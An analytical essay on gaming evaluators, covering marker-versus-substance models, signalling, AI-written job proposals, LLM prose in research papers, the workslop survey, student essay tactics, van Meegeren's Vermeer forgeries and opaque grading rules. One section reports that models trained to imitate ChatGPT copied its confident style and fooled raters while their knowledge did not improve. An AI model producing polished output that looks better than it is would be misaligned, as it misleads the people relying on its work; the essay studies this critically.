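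A simpler example shows how the editor's own ability to detect substance matters. Suppose an hour spent on the substance of an essay yields 1 unit of substance and e = 0.5 units of markers, because a good idea tends to bring some of the usual signs with it. An hour spent on markers alone yields k = 2 units of markers. The editor's verdict is

V = pS + (1 − p)M,

where S is substance, M is markers and p is the weight she can put on substance, given how well she detects it. An hour on substance then earns p + (1 − p)e, and an hour on markers earns (1 − p)k. Markers alone pay better when

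p < (k − e)/(1 + k − e),

which is 0.6 with these numbers. If the editor's p is 0.7, an hour on substance earns 0.85 and an hour on markers only 0.6, so even a writer who cares about nothing but her verdict will work on substance.

Suppose a writing tool raises k to 8. The threshold rises to about 0.88, and an hour on markers earns 2.4. The writer switches to markers, although the editor hasn't changed how she reads. She could get him to work on substance again by giving it more weight, but only if she can detect it well enough.

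The tool has this effect because it helps with markers but not with substance. If an hour on substance yields s units instead of 1, the threshold becomes (k − e)/(s + k − e).

| | Substance from an hour on substance (s) | Markers from an hour on substance (e) | Markers from an hour on markers alone (k) | Markers alone pay better if p is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tool | 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.60 |
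| Tool speeds up only work on markers | 1 | 0.5 | 8 | 0.88 |
| Tool speeds up both kinds of work | 4 | 2 | 8 | 0.60 |
| Tool speeds up only work on substance | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

A tool that makes all writing four times faster therefore leaves the incentive where it was. (The thresholds depend on the units in which one measures substance and markers, so 0.6 does not mean 60 per cent of the editor's attention.)

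The linear formula's most important omission is probably that each additional marker impresses the editor less. Few editors are twice as impressed by six borrowed scientific terms as by three. Suppose p is 0.5, the writer has five hours, and the editor ignores any markers beyond 4 units. Without the tool, the writer spends one hour on markers and four on substance. With it, the markers take 12 minutes, which leaves 4.8 hours for substance. The tool improves his essay, whereas under the linear formula he would have spent all five hours on markers with or without it. Kleinberg and Raghavan's model allows for such diminishing returns.

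That good result depends on the ceiling staying fixed. If the editor compares essays with one another, she may expect more polish once everyone has the tool. She may also reject any essay in which she cannot find a real idea, however polished it is, and a weighted sum cannot represent that rule. The formula also describes only one writer, but some people find insight or polish much easier than others do.

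### When a marker is informative

The theory of signalling, which the economist Michael Spence set out in 1973, depends on differences between contributors. A marker can be informative even if producing it does nothing for the substance, as long as it is harder to produce for people who lack the substance. Anybody could produce it, but only those with the substance find it worthwhile.

Suppose a worker gains £60 if an employer believes he is good at his job. Each unit of polish in his application costs a good worker £10 and a weak worker £20. Three units would cost a weak worker the whole £60, so he has nothing to gain from them. A good worker would still come out £30 ahead, so an employer who sees three units can infer that the applicant is good.

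Suppose a tool now cuts the cost of a unit of polish to £1 for the good worker and £1.20 for the weak one. The weak worker can afford anything short of 50 units, so the good worker needs 50 to stand out, which costs him £50. He spends more on polish than before, even though each unit costs him a tenth as much. This is because he must spend £60 multiplied by the ratio of his unit cost to the weak worker's, and the tool has raised that ratio from one half to five sixths.

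Vaccari (2026), in *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling*, reaches a similar result with a fuller model, in which AI companies choose their tools and prices. AI assistance narrows the gap in effort between able and less able people, so able people may have to produce so much more to prove their ability that the extra work outweighs what the tool saves them. In other cases, standing out isn't worth the effort, and both groups submit the same work. The second outcome seems likely for cover letters, since a letter can be tailored to a job only so well. Vaccari contrasts such work with evidence that is harder to produce with AI, such as a supervised work trial.

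Tailoring a cover letter presumably doesn't make anyone better at the job, so a rule that rewards it encourages gaming as Miller and colleagues define it. But tailored letters can still help an employer choose, as long as good workers find them easier to write than weaker ones do.

### Evidence from job proposals and research papers

Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, compared proposals for coding jobs on Freelancer.com from before and after large language models (LLMs) such as ChatGPT came into wide use. Workers on the site bid for short jobs with a price and a written proposal. Galdin and Silbert had an LLM score the proposals from 0 to 18, mainly for how closely each fitted the job advertised, and used click records to estimate how long the worker had spent on each one.

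Before LLMs, a worker's proposals fit the job better when he spent longer on them. A proposal whose fit was one standard deviation better raised his chance of being hired as much as bidding about $26 less. Among workers who were hired, those whose proposals scored 3 points higher were roughly 5 percentage points more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating.

In April 2023 the platform introduced a tool that writes proposals. Proposals written with it averaged 11.9 points, against 5.2 for proposals from before LLMs, and among the tool-written ones, those that took more time tended to score lower. In the later data, a proposal's score no longer predicted a five-star result, but the time a worker had spent still did, almost as strongly as before.

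We would expect this if employers wanted careful workers and a tailored proposal had been a marker of care. The evidence is observational, and the later ratings cover only 1,659 hires. Galdin and Silbert also note that they could see results only for workers who were hired. An employer who hires someone with a poor proposal may have seen another merit in that worker, which would make proposals look less informative than they are.

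Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied the same tool using data on jobs in internet marketing and PHP, a programming language for websites. Workers who had previously tailored their letters least gained most from it, so it did narrow the gap. After its launch, the correlation between tailoring and getting a reply fell by 52 per cent. It also fell for letters written without the tool, presumably because employers could not tell which letters were written with it. The correlation between replies and workers' reputation scores, which summarise their past work on the platform, rose by 22 per cent.

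These employers seem to have noticed that the marker had lost its value and given it less weight. The worked example leaves out this adjustment because it holds p fixed. Cui and colleagues found no change in overall hiring or job completion, though their data end five months after the launch. In Galdin and Silbert's simulation of a market where written proposals reveal nothing, employers hired the ablest fifth of workers 19 per cent less often and the least able fifth 14 per cent more often. Relying on reputation instead may protect employers, but good newcomers don't have one yet.

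Something similar may have happened to academic prose. In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) used the abstracts of preprints (papers posted before peer review) to estimate which authors had used an LLM. They measured the writing's complexity by sentence and word length. More complex writing went with a higher chance of publication in a peer-reviewed venue among papers without signs of LLM use, but a lower chance among LLM-assisted papers. Reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to a machine learning conference showed the same reversal.

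Kusumegi and colleagues conclude that complex LLM prose often disguises weak research. But they judge research quality by publication and review scores, which are also graders' verdicts. Reviewers may have come to dislike the style regardless of content, or researchers with weaker results may have used LLMs more heavily. Giving reviewers plain and ornate versions of the same paper would help separate these explanations. The data also stop in June 2024, so they provide little evidence about newer models.

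### The workslop survey

In September 2025, a *Harvard Business Review* article, *AI-Generated “Workslop” Is Destroying Productivity*, gave offices a word for AI-generated work that "masquerades as good work" but lacks the substance to advance a task (Niederhoffer, Kellerman and colleagues, 2025, quoted on Willison's blog, 2025). Niederhoffer and colleagues object that workslop shifts effort from the sender to the recipient, who has to interpret, correct or redo the work.

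BetterUp Labs and Stanford University's Social Media Lab surveyed 1,150 full-time desk workers in the United States online. Forty per cent said they had received workslop in the past month. According to Slashdot's *AI-Generated 'Workslop' Is Destroying Productivity*, respondents estimated that 15.4 per cent of the content they received was workslop, and spent an average of one hour and 56 minutes dealing with each incident.

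BetterUp estimates that workslop costs $186 a month per employee, or $9 million a year for a company of 10,000 people. The two figures are consistent only if the $186 applies to the 40 per cent who received any workslop. If it applied to every employee, the total would be about $22 million.

BetterUp is a leadership coaching platform (Axios, *AI "workslop" sabotages productivity, study finds*, 2025). Its infographic on workslop calls the problem one of leadership and then recommends its own product. BetterUp therefore has a reason to like large figures. That doesn't make the figures wrong, but the survey has few safeguards against inflated ones. Respondents had to guess which documents came from an AI system, judge whether they lacked substance, and remember how long they had spent on them. The headline figures also include no comparison with the time bad memos wasted before AI.

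The survey could also have missed a lot of workslop, because recipients can report it only if they recognise it. The survey is reasonable evidence that many people believe they receive polished but empty work, but poor evidence of how often such work fools its readers.

Later writing has changed the definition of workslop more than it has improved the measurements. Niederhoffer, Robichaux and Hancock (2026), in *Why People Create AI “Workslop”*, describe it as low-effort AI-generated work that looks polished but wastes the recipient's time. Kommers et al. (2026), in *Why Slop Matters*, also include effort, listing superficial competence, "asymmetric effort" and mass producibility as typical properties of AI slop. They concede that the concept is still at a "you-know-it-when-you-see-it" stage. Effort is hard to build into the definition because the recipient sees only the document. In June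 2026, The Next Web's *Harvard Business Review warns AI ‘workslop’ is rotting companies from the inside* still gave the cost as $9 million a year.

Separately from BetterUp's research, Lockey and Gillespie (2025) report in *AI ‘workslop’ is creating unnecessary extra work* that 66 per cent of employees who use AI at work have relied on its output without evaluating it. Some of that output was no doubt good, but employees who don't check it can send colleagues workslop without meaning to deceive anyone.

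## How contributors learn the markers from accepted work

The argument's third premise is that contributors can learn a grader's surface markers from accepted work, even though nobody states them. The writer who studied the editor's forty essays may well have been looking for insight. But the insightful essays also had personal scenes and borrowed terms, and a personal scene is much easier to spot than what makes an idea good.

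### What four essays can teach

In a smaller example, a writer knows that an editor accepted two essays, both deep and polished, and rejected two others, both shallow and rough.

Four rules fit all four decisions: she accepts deep essays, she accepts polished essays, she requires both qualities, or she accepts either. Since each rule predicts exactly what happened, the decisions should not change the odds he gives one rule against another.

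Fifty more essays of each kind would leave him in the same position, though they would help him discard coincidences. If he lists 80 irrelevant features, each of which turns up at random in half of all essays, about five will by luck appear in both accepted essays and neither rejected one. With ten essays of each kind, probably none will. More examples don't rule out polish, because it tends to accompany depth. People who think hard about an essay tend to revise it as well.

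To separate the rules, he needs essays in which the two qualities come apart.

| The editor's rule | A deep but rough essay | A shallow but polished essay |
|---|---|---|
| Depth is enough | accepts | rejects |
| Polish is enough | rejects | accepts |
| She insists on both | rejects | rejects |
| Either will do | accepts | accepts |

One such essay narrows the possibilities to two rules, and he needs both kinds to settle on one.

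Writers rarely see the shallow but polished essays that the editor rejects, because magazines don't print them. They also rarely see the deep but rough essays she accepts in their rough form, because a copy editor polishes them before publication. To learn from either kind, a writer must also be able to tell deep essays from shallow ones, and he may need examples to learn that.

Copy editing can hide from contributors that the editor accepts rough essays. If a tenth of the deep essays that reach the magazine are rough, and the editor cares only about depth, about four of her forty acceptances will have been rough when they arrived. A writer who read all forty manuscripts would have less than a 2 per cent chance of finding no rough ones, but a writer who reads the printed versions finds none because the copy editor has fixed them.

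Even a writer who guesses that the grader wants depth may work on the markers, because he knows what to type when the rule is "open with a personal scene" but not when it is "be deep".

### The "rules of the game"

Students have good reason to study their graders. Times Higher Education reported that the psychologists Linda Norton, Thomas Dickins and Neil McLaughlin Cook had asked undergraduates at the Liverpool Institute of Higher Education how they made sure they did well in essays. First-year students admitted to choosing the easiest title, using obscure references and scattering in impressive technical terms.

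The references may have been a good choice, since Norton's 1990 study had found that essays citing more of them got higher marks. Adding references or jargon that the essay doesn't need is gaming if it raises the mark. Choosing the easiest title is less clearly gaming, because a student may write a better essay on a question she understands, even if that question tests her ability less.

Third-year students had developed more of these tricks than first-years, as we would expect if students learn them from the marks and model essays they see during a degree. But the difference could also arise because some weaker students drop out before the third year, or because students close to graduating are more willing to admit what they do.

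In *The pressures of assessment in undergraduate courses*, Norton, Tilley and colleagues (2001) surveyed 267 third-year psychology students at four British institutions about how they studied, whether they cheated, and which essay-writing tactics they used. The researchers called these tactics "rules of the game". Both tactics and cheating were widespread, and students who used more tactics also tended to cheat more.

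Students who used more tactics also tended to take a deep approach to learning, which means studying in order to understand. This suggests that gamers and honest workers are not separate groups, because if they were, we would expect the students who used the most tactics to be the least interested in the subject. Tactics also correlated positively with fear of failure. Cheating, by contrast, correlated with sticking closely to the syllabus and making less use of evidence.

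Most of the correlations between study habits and these behaviours were small. If half the students took a deep approach and half used many tactics, a correlation of 0.2 would mean that 60 per cent of the deep learners used many tactics, compared with 40 per cent of the others. A tutor who knew that a student used many tactics could infer very little about whether she wanted to understand the subject, though she would be slightly more likely to want to than a student who used few.

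Ambition could explain the result, since a student who badly wants a first has reason both to understand the material and to please the marker. Understanding may also make the tactics easier, because a student who has read widely can cite obscure references and scatter technical terms convincingly. The answers are self-reports, so thoughtful students may just be more aware of their own tactics. Under any of these explanations, a tutor would be wrong to conclude from a padded bibliography that the student doesn't understand the material.

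### Forgeries that became exemplars

The students learned from standards that stayed roughly the same. A successful imitation can also change the standard, because once a grader accepts it, it becomes an example of acceptable work. Han van Meegeren's forgeries are probably the best-known case.

Van Meegeren was a Dutch painter whom critics considered skilled but unoriginal. In 1932 he moved to the south of France and began working out how to fake a seventeenth-century painting. He bought old canvases, ground pigments such as lapis lazuli by old recipes, and made badger-hair brushes like those Vermeer was thought to have used. Oil paint takes many decades to harden fully, so he mixed in a synthetic resin and baked the pictures at a little over 100 °C. Then he rolled them over a cylinder to crack the surface and filled the cracks with ink.

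Two of his trial pieces, one of a woman reading and one of a woman playing music, closely followed known Vermeers. He didn't sell them. Such close imitations carried some risk. In 1932 Abraham Bredius, a leading authority on Dutch art, had dismissed a supposed Vermeer landscape as an eighteenth-century picture with scraps of the *View of Delft* put into it.

Van Meegeren made his fortune with *The Supper at Emmaus*, a forgery designed to match what experts expected of Vermeer. They thought Vermeer had studied in Italy, so van Meegeren based the picture on Caravaggio's painting of the same subject, which gave them apparent evidence for their theory.

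Bredius examined the picture in September 1937 and wrote in *The Burlington Magazine* that it was perhaps Vermeer's masterpiece. He called it "quite different from all his other paintings and yet every inch a Vermeer", in a passage reproduced on the website Essential Vermeer. He also said that he needed neither the signature nor the *pointillés* on the bread, the small dots of paint Vermeer used to show light, to convince him. A forger can learn markers like these from genuine works. Bredius may have been right that he could do without them, but a grader's own assurance is weak evidence of that.

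The picture also passed the usual technical checks, including X-rays and a test of the paint's resistance to solvents. The Rembrandt Society bought it for 520,000 guilders, with help from a shipowner, and gave it to a museum in Rotterdam. In 1938 the museum exhibited it with 450 Dutch old masters, and one reviewer called it the spiritual centre of the show.

Van Meegeren later painted at least five more biblical scenes in Vermeer's manner, including a *Last Supper* and a *Christ with the Adulteress*. Hardly any genuine Vermeers show biblical subjects, so anyone judging these pictures would naturally compare them with the *Emmaus*. According to Essential Vermeer, only a handful of art historians and connoisseurs recognized his paintings as forgeries.

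Experts judge a newly found picture by comparing it with works they already accept as the artist's. The philosopher Nelson Goodman argued in *Languages of Art* (1968) that once experts accepted a van Meegeren forgery, they compared the next picture with it too, which made his next forgery harder to reject.

How fast a standard shifts in this way depends on how the grader uses her exemplars. Suppose all the genuine Vermeers are at zero on some scale of style, and an expert accepts any picture within one unit of the nearest accepted one. The first fake can be at 1, the second at 2 and the sixth at 6. If she instead accepts any picture within one unit of the average of everything accepted so far, and starts with 35 genuine works, the sixth fake can be no further out than about 1.13. Comparing each picture with the nearest accepted one makes an expert far easier to mislead, and experts judging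 biblical scenes were probably doing something closer to that.

The later sales have another possible explanation besides Goodman's. During the war, museums had put most of the genuine Vermeers into storage, so experts could not compare the new pictures with them. Van Meegeren's work was getting worse as his health declined, which suggests that buyers had become easier to fool, though it doesn't show why.

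Van Meegeren's fraud came out because of one of his customers, Hermann Göring, who had traded 137 looted paintings for *Christ with the Adulteress*. In May 1945 the Dutch authorities arrested van Meegeren for selling a national treasure to the enemy. He confessed that he had painted it himself, and to prove it he painted another "Vermeer" in front of witnesses. A commission of experts later found resins in his paint that nobody had made before the twentieth century.

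Goodman also considered a case in which you see an original and a perfect fake side by side. You can't see any difference, but a laboratory has told you which is which. Goodman held that this knowledge already makes an aesthetic difference to you, partly because it changes how you should look at the two pictures. You now know there may be a difference to find, and looking at them can train you to find it.

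The exposed forgeries gave experts a set of works known to have the markers without the substance, which the writer with four essays lacked. Goodman thought this was why ordinary viewers could later tell van Meegerens from Vermeers when specialists in the 1930s could not. The labels have to be right, though, and Allesøe points out in *Goodman and Cavell on fakes* that experts can be wrong about which works are fakes. Here the labels came from a confession and a chemical analysis, neither of which depended on anyone's ability to recognize a Vermeer by looking at it.

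Philosophers disagree about whether forgery reveals anything about aesthetic value. Reviewing a collection of essays on van Meegeren, a critic in the London Review of Books thought philosophers had worked on the question for years with little success. Goodman's point about how people learn to see a difference would hold even if it had no bearing on the value of the paintings.

### Imitating a chatbot

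It is hard to measure how much substance a student or forger picks up along with the style. It is easier with language models, because researchers can test the same model before and after it learns from a set of examples.

In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) trained weaker models on the answers of ChatGPT, then one of the strongest systems available. They started with freely available models that had 1.5 to 13 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, and trained them to reproduce ChatGPT's side of conversations that people had posted online. The largest training set had 150 million tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

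About 70 crowd workers then compared the imitators' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 new requests, without knowing which was which. They rated about 70 per cent of the best imitator's answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. Gudibande and colleagues had removed requests for computer code because the workers could not reliably judge the answers.

The models had learnt the style. The table compares their answers with ChatGPT's answers to the same requests. Its last column shows how closely a second answer from ChatGPT matched the first, which gives a rough upper limit on how closely the models could be expected to match.

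| | Before imitation | After 150 million tokens | ChatGPT's second answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses a list when ChatGPT does | 13% | 81% | 83% |
| Ends with a summary when ChatGPT does | 2% | 48% | 55% |
| Correlation with the length of ChatGPT's answer | −0.11 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Has an authoritative tone, as judged by GPT-4 | 57% | 98% | 98% |

The imitation models' knowledge had not improved. On Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, the 13-billion-parameter model scored 20 per cent before it was trained to imitate ChatGPT and 15 per cent afterwards, while ChatGPT scored 31. More imitation data did not help on the tests of general knowledge or coding. In one example, ChatGPT and the imitator both explained a technical method with an overview, a list of differences and a summary, but ChatGPT's explanation was mostly correct and almost nothing in the imitator's was.

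The score may have fallen from 20 to 15 because the test requires a short, exact answer and the model had been learning to chat, not because it had forgotten things. Gudibande and colleagues also suspected that the conversational training conflicted with the tests. But that conflict cannot explain why the raters thought so highly of answers that were so often wrong. They concluded that a confident, well-organised answer easily fools people who lack expertise or have little time.

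Narrower examples worked much better. Training the same model on 6,000 short factual questions and answers from ChatGPT raised its score from 20 to 27, nearly two thirds of the way to ChatGPT's. Some of that gain may have come from learning the expected form of an answer, but the result shows that imitation can improve performance when the examples closely match the task.

These models are now outdated, and the experiment doesn't show what current systems can learn from one another. Later work supports the finding about style but qualifies the one about ability. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) summarizes earlier evidence that training on examples mainly shifts a model's choice of stylistic words and leaves its representation of meaning largely intact. *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Raghavendra and colleagues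 in which style stopped improving after as few as 100 examples, while reasoning kept improving with more examples.

A contributor may learn the style of accepted work early and the skill much later, if the examples contain enough of the skill to learn from. That is more hopeful than if imitation taught only style, but the work will look better than it is for some time, which is a problem for a grader who reads quickly.

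*What Broke & Why* (2026), a set of practical lessons from training models, attributes the gap to the fact that imitation "does not learn to grade". A model that imitates an expert learns to follow the expert's path, but not why it was good or what to do when a new case doesn't resemble the examples. The forty essays have the same limitation, because they show the writer what insightful people wrote but not which ideas they threw away or why.

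### Gaming without intending to

Van Meegeren deliberately passed off his own paintings as Vermeers, but people can also learn markers without any plan to deceive, as the imitation models did.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI and human reasoning, calls one common version of this "guessing the teacher's password". A pupil hears that plants grow by photosynthesis, writes the word in a test and gets the mark. If the teacher then asks where most of an oak tree's dry weight came from, the pupil may well say the soil, although photosynthesis builds most of it from carbon dioxide in the air. He hasn't cheated, and he probably thinks he understands the subject, because the ticks on his test are the best evidence he has.

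*Goodhart's Imperius*, an essay based on a class at Center for Applied Rationality workshops around 2017, suggests how such habits form. Scientists gave monkeys juice for doing a task correctly and recorded a burst of dopamine, a chemical involved in learning from rewards. After a while, the burst came when a "victory" screen appeared, before the juice. The essay argues that our brains likewise reward us for whatever has tended to come before success, often without our noticing.

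One of its examples is a man who is trying to lose weight and weighs himself every day. After a few bad readings, even glancing at the scale is unpleasant, and eventually he stops noticing it, so he no longer sees bad numbers but hasn't lost any weight. A writer could go wrong in a similar way. The editor takes weeks to decide, but he feels a small satisfaction as soon as he writes the kind of opening she usually likes, so he learns to write more openings like it.

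The essay, which is presented as speculative, makes four claims. By its estimate, a reader who gives each claim a 70 per cent chance, and then halves the result out of scepticism, should still think there is a 12 per cent chance that this is happening to him. This calculation treats the claims as independent, which they probably aren't. One reader objected that people function fairly well, so most of the proxies they learn must be good ones. The reply was that this is true but not very reassuring, because our brains were only just good enough for the surroundings in which they evolved, and we have changed those surroundings. Likewise, a habit of writing polished openings may have served a writer well until a tool made polish easy.

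Academic taste could form in the same way. A doctoral student who has read two hundred published papers will have a sense of what a good paper looks like. Perhaps it has a new term for its main idea and many equations. She may then feel that her own best result, a careful check that settles an old dispute, is not quite a paper yet, and add a model it doesn't need. She would honestly say she was making the work more thorough.

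A contributor who learned the marker from accepted papers may be refereeing papers herself in a few years. If she finds papers without it a little thin, the marker has become part of a grader's standard even though nobody tried to deceive anyone. Asking contributors about their motives would not reveal the problem, because the sincere ones would deny any intent to deceive.

### When imitation teaches the skill

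People also learn real skills by imitation. The Matsushita engineer who apprenticed herself to a baker began by copying him, and her team could bake a loaf to check what she had learnt. Teachers likewise show students good essays, hoping they will learn from them what a list of criteria can't convey.

Students generally like exemplars. Handley and Williams (2011), in *From copying to learning*, studied 400 students whose teachers gave them annotated exemplars online. According to the summary in *Are Assessment Exemplars Perceived to Support Self-Regulated Learning in Teacher Education?* (2018), most found them a useful guide to structure, layout and what the teachers expected, and some wanted to match or beat the standard they saw. Structure and layout are also the easiest things to copy, so the students' approval does not show that they learnt much else.

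In *Making productive use of exemplars*, To and Carless (2015) looked at how teachers can encourage students to do more than copy. They worked with 137 first-year business students in Hong Kong who had to write a 500-word argumentative essay in English. In a class of about an hour, the students compared a good and a weak essay by earlier students, first in small groups and then with their teacher. In a second set of classes, short student presentations replaced much of the teacher's part, and students were asked how they would improve the weak essay.

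The exemplars covered different topics from the students' own essays, so students could copy little of the content. One student noted that the sample was about an unethical restaurant owner while his essay was about the minimum wage, and worked out that he would need figures such as the unemployment rate. He learned from the exemplar that a claim needs evidence, but had to decide for himself what would count as evidence for his own claim.

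Most students followed the patterns of the exemplars in their own words, although a few borrowed a phrase and used it wrongly. To and Carless tentatively call the first kind of imitation positive and the second negative, because the students who copied phrases didn't understand them, but they admit there are grey areas between the two. One student said he used to think a grade A essay meant perfect grammar and varied vocabulary, but now knew it also needed examples, statistics and an introduction that draws the reader's attention. The examples and statistics may make his argument sounder, but the introduction could be another personal scene.

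The study had no data on achievement, and the evidence from other studies is mixed. In a 2003 study by Rust and colleagues, students who marked two exemplars and then attended a workshop about them did better in their coursework, but the workshop was optional and may have attracted keener students. *Are Assessment Exemplars Perceived to Support Self-Regulated Learning in Teacher Education?* also cites a study that found no improvement despite the students' enthusiasm, and another that found no significant effect over four years.

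A student's marks could rise because she has learnt to argue or because she has learnt what her tutor likes, and we can't tell which from the marks alone. A better test would be to set her a task for which the familiar pattern doesn't work, or to get a verdict on her essay that takes longer to reach.

The choice of exemplars probably matters as much as the discussion. Royce Sadler, an influential advocate of exemplars, recommended showing students several, which helps them see that good work can take different forms and not equate quality with any one style. An observer of the Hong Kong classes noticed that most groups concentrated on the good essay's merits and few discussed its faults. If the good essay was better in every respect, students could pick it out by its polish alone, just as the writer with four essays could.

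A teacher could avoid this by choosing a pair in which each essay has only one of the qualities, such as a clumsy essay with a sound argument and a fluent one whose evidence doesn't support its conclusion. She would ask the class which deserves the higher mark, then explain her own answer. But to choose such a pair, she has to be able to tell a sound argument from a fluent one herself.

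## Whether leaving the standard unstated prevents gaming

A teacher discusses exemplars with her class to tell students more about her standard, but a grader who worries about gaming may prefer to reveal less. If contributors don't know what earns a good verdict, perhaps they will have to do everything well.

Students who don't know which three of ten topics will come up in an exam should revise all ten, instead of only those three. Jeremy Bentham recommended this kind of secrecy for civil service tests in 1830, because it would make "aptitude of equal necessity in relation to every part". Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018) quote Bentham in *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision* and turn his idea into an economic model.

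*U.S. News* ranked American law schools by a published formula, in which selectivity counted for 25 per cent and graduates' employment for 20 per cent. Some schools admitted fewer full-time students to raise their median test scores, and some created make-work jobs for their own graduates. Legal scholars argued that a less transparent method would make such tricks harder.

### A coin toss that balances effort

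Suppose an editor can measure the research and the prose in an essay, each with some random error. She wants both, and an essay that is strong on one and weak on the other is worth little to her. Each writer finds one of the two easier, and only he knows which. His effort costs him

½(e₁ + λe₂)²,

where e₁ is his effort on the easier task, e₂ is his effort on the harder one, and λ is how many times as costly the harder one is.

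If the editor announces that she will pay equally for research and prose, a writer who finds research easier will do only research. With λ at 1.2, she could make him willing to do both by paying 1.2 times as much for prose. But a writer who finds prose easier would then work only on prose. Letting writers choose between two contracts doesn't help, because each will choose the one that pays more for what he finds easy. Ederer and colleagues prove that no menu of announced pay rates can get both kinds of writer to work on both tasks.

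Now suppose she tosses a coin and keeps the result to herself until the essay is in. Heads means she pays β for each unit of research and kβ for each unit of prose, and tails means the reverse, with k somewhere between −1 and 1. A writer who dislikes risk will protect himself by doing some of each. As long as he works on both, the gap between his efforts is

e₁ − e₂ = ln[(λ − k)/(1 − kλ)] / [rβ(1 − k)],

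where r measures how much he dislikes risk. The table shows his efforts if λ is 1.2, β is 22, and the coin decides which task earns anything at all (k = 0).

| The writer | Effort on the easier task | Effort on the harder task |
|---|---|---|
| doesn't mind risk | 11.0 | 0 |
| dislikes it a little (rβ = 0.05) | 6.5 | 2.9 |
| dislikes it four times as much (rβ = 0.2) | 5.0 | 4.1 |

This balance costs the editor money, because a writer who dislikes risk will want a higher average fee if a coin flip decides part of it. Basing most of his pay on one measurement also exposes him more to errors in that measurement. If she weighted the two measurements equally, their errors would partly cancel out.

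The coin toss is most likely to be worth using when writers only slightly prefer one task, when they strongly dislike risk, when the editor cares a great deal about balance, and when her measurement errors are small or tend to go the same way for both tasks. In some extreme cases, she does almost as well as if she knew which task each writer found easier. Announced rates are better if she does know this, if writers don't dislike risk enough to work on both tasks, or if she cares too little about balance.

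The result is purely theoretical and compares only simple payment rules, in which pay rises in proportion to measured performance. Ederer and colleagues acknowledge that an announced contract could beat the coin toss if it were complicated enough, though writers might struggle to understand it.

### Why a tacit standard is different

An editor who can't explain her standard leaves a new writer uncertain, as the coin does. But the coin is tossed again for each essay, while her tastes can stay the same. If she has a lasting weakness for personal scenes, he learns a little more about it from every verdict and has less and less reason to hedge.

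The model also assumes that both tasks are worth doing. Bentham's candidates could prepare for an unknown question only by learning more of the subject. An uncertain writer, however, will spread his effort across everything he thinks the editor might like, which could include a personal scene and a term borrowed from biology as well as a better idea. Secrecy makes him do more of these things, and some of them may be worthless.

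Hedging depends on how much is at stake. A student whose degree rests on one exam has a strong reason to study everything. A writer who sells thirty essays a year can afford to lose an occasional fee, so he has less reason to hedge against any one verdict.

### Finding one feature among 32

A writer can quickly discover an editor's fixed standard even if she never states it. Suppose he lists 32 features that might sway her, and she accepts an essay if and only if it has one particular feature on that list. He can identify the feature with five essays.

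He numbers the features from 0 to 31 and writes each number as five binary digits. His first essay contains every feature whose first digit is 1, his second contains every feature whose second digit is 1, and so on. He writes down 1 for each acceptance and 0 for each rejection. If the verdicts are accept, reject, accept, accept, reject, he gets 10110, which is binary for 22, so the editor is responding to feature 22. Each verdict halves the number of possibilities, so 1,024 features would take only ten essays.

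Real standards are rarely this simple. If the editor might insist on any combination of the 32 features, the writer could submit 32 essays, each leaving out a different one, and see which omissions lead to rejection. Or he could put all 32 into every essay without finding out which ones matter. At 20 minutes per feature, that would take him over ten hours an essay, and the result would probably look ridiculous. Secrecy can therefore discourage gaming by making it more work, even when it doesn't make it impossible.

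Inconsistent verdicts make the search longer. Suppose only one feature matters, but the editor gives the wrong verdict one time in five. The writer could repeat each of his five trials 11 times and go by the majority verdict. He would then identify the right feature about 94 per cent of the time, but he would need 55 essays instead of five. The same errors, though, also make the editor reject essays she should accept.

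A submission fee makes each trial more expensive. If a trial costs a writer £60 in fees and time, and knowing the feature is worth £100 on each later essay, he recovers the cost of five trials after three later essays and the cost of 55 trials after 33. The fee may deter an occasional contributor, but it also deters honest writers. A regular contributor may still find the search worthwhile, and so may eleven friends who submit five essays each and compare notes.

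Changing editors can make what a writer has learned about the old editor's tastes useless. If the editor changes after every 20 of his submissions, a writer who needs five trials to learn what she rewards can use that knowledge on the other 15, but one who needs 55 never finishes learning it. This protects the magazine only if the new editor has different tastes. If she learned what a good essay looks like from the magazine's back issues, she may well share her predecessor's weakness for personal scenes.

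### When contributors guess wrong

Until the writer has worked out the grader's rule, he will make mistakes. These can help the grader, but they can also make her verdicts less accurate.

In *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021), Ghalme, Nair and colleagues study a lender that expects applicants to inflate their scores, for instance by opening several credit cards, and requires a higher score to compensate. They define the "price of opacity" as the lender's error rate when it hides its rule minus its error rate when it publishes it.

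Suppose an applicant deserves a loan if his true score is at least 50, and anyone can add up to 10 points to the score the lender sees. The lender sets the bar at 60. If it publishes the bar, everyone who deserves a loan can reach it, and nobody else can. If it keeps the bar secret and applicants think it is 58, deserving applicants who start below 58 raise their scores only to 58 and fail. Those between 58 and 60 think they have already passed, so they do nothing and also fail. The two-point error therefore denies a loan to everyone whose true score is between 50 and 60. Guessing too high does less damage to the lender's accuracy. If applicants think the bar is 62, the only deserving applicants who miss out are those between 50 and 52, who think they can't reach it, though many others add more points than they need.

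Ghalme and colleagues tested this with 20,222 records from Prosper, a website where people lend to one another. They simulated applicants who learned the lender's rule from examples and then changed features such as the amount they asked to borrow. When applicants had seen few examples, secrecy raised the lender's error rate by about 9 percentage points. After 4,096 examples each, the increase was still about 4 points.

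These figures depend on the lender having raised the bar to guard against gaming. When applicants knew too little to game the rule, the higher bar made the lender refuse deserving people. The price of opacity can also be negative, since a lender who hides the rule and makes no allowance for gaming can do better than the best lender who publishes it. The applicants' responses were simulated, and "deserving" meant having a good risk score from Prosper, whether or not the borrower would have repaid.

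An editor who suspects writers of polishing their essays to impress her could make the lender's mistake. If she responds by rejecting anything that isn't exceptionally polished, she will lose good essays by people who didn't know polish mattered.

### Who gets to know

Secrecy also affects people unequally. In another simulation, Ghalme and colleagues let each Prosper user learn from the results of people up to two steps away in the site's social network. One well-connected user correctly worked out that she would get a loan without changing anything. Another user would also have got a loan without changing anything, but nearly all her contacts had been refused. This misled her into changing her application, and she lost the loan.

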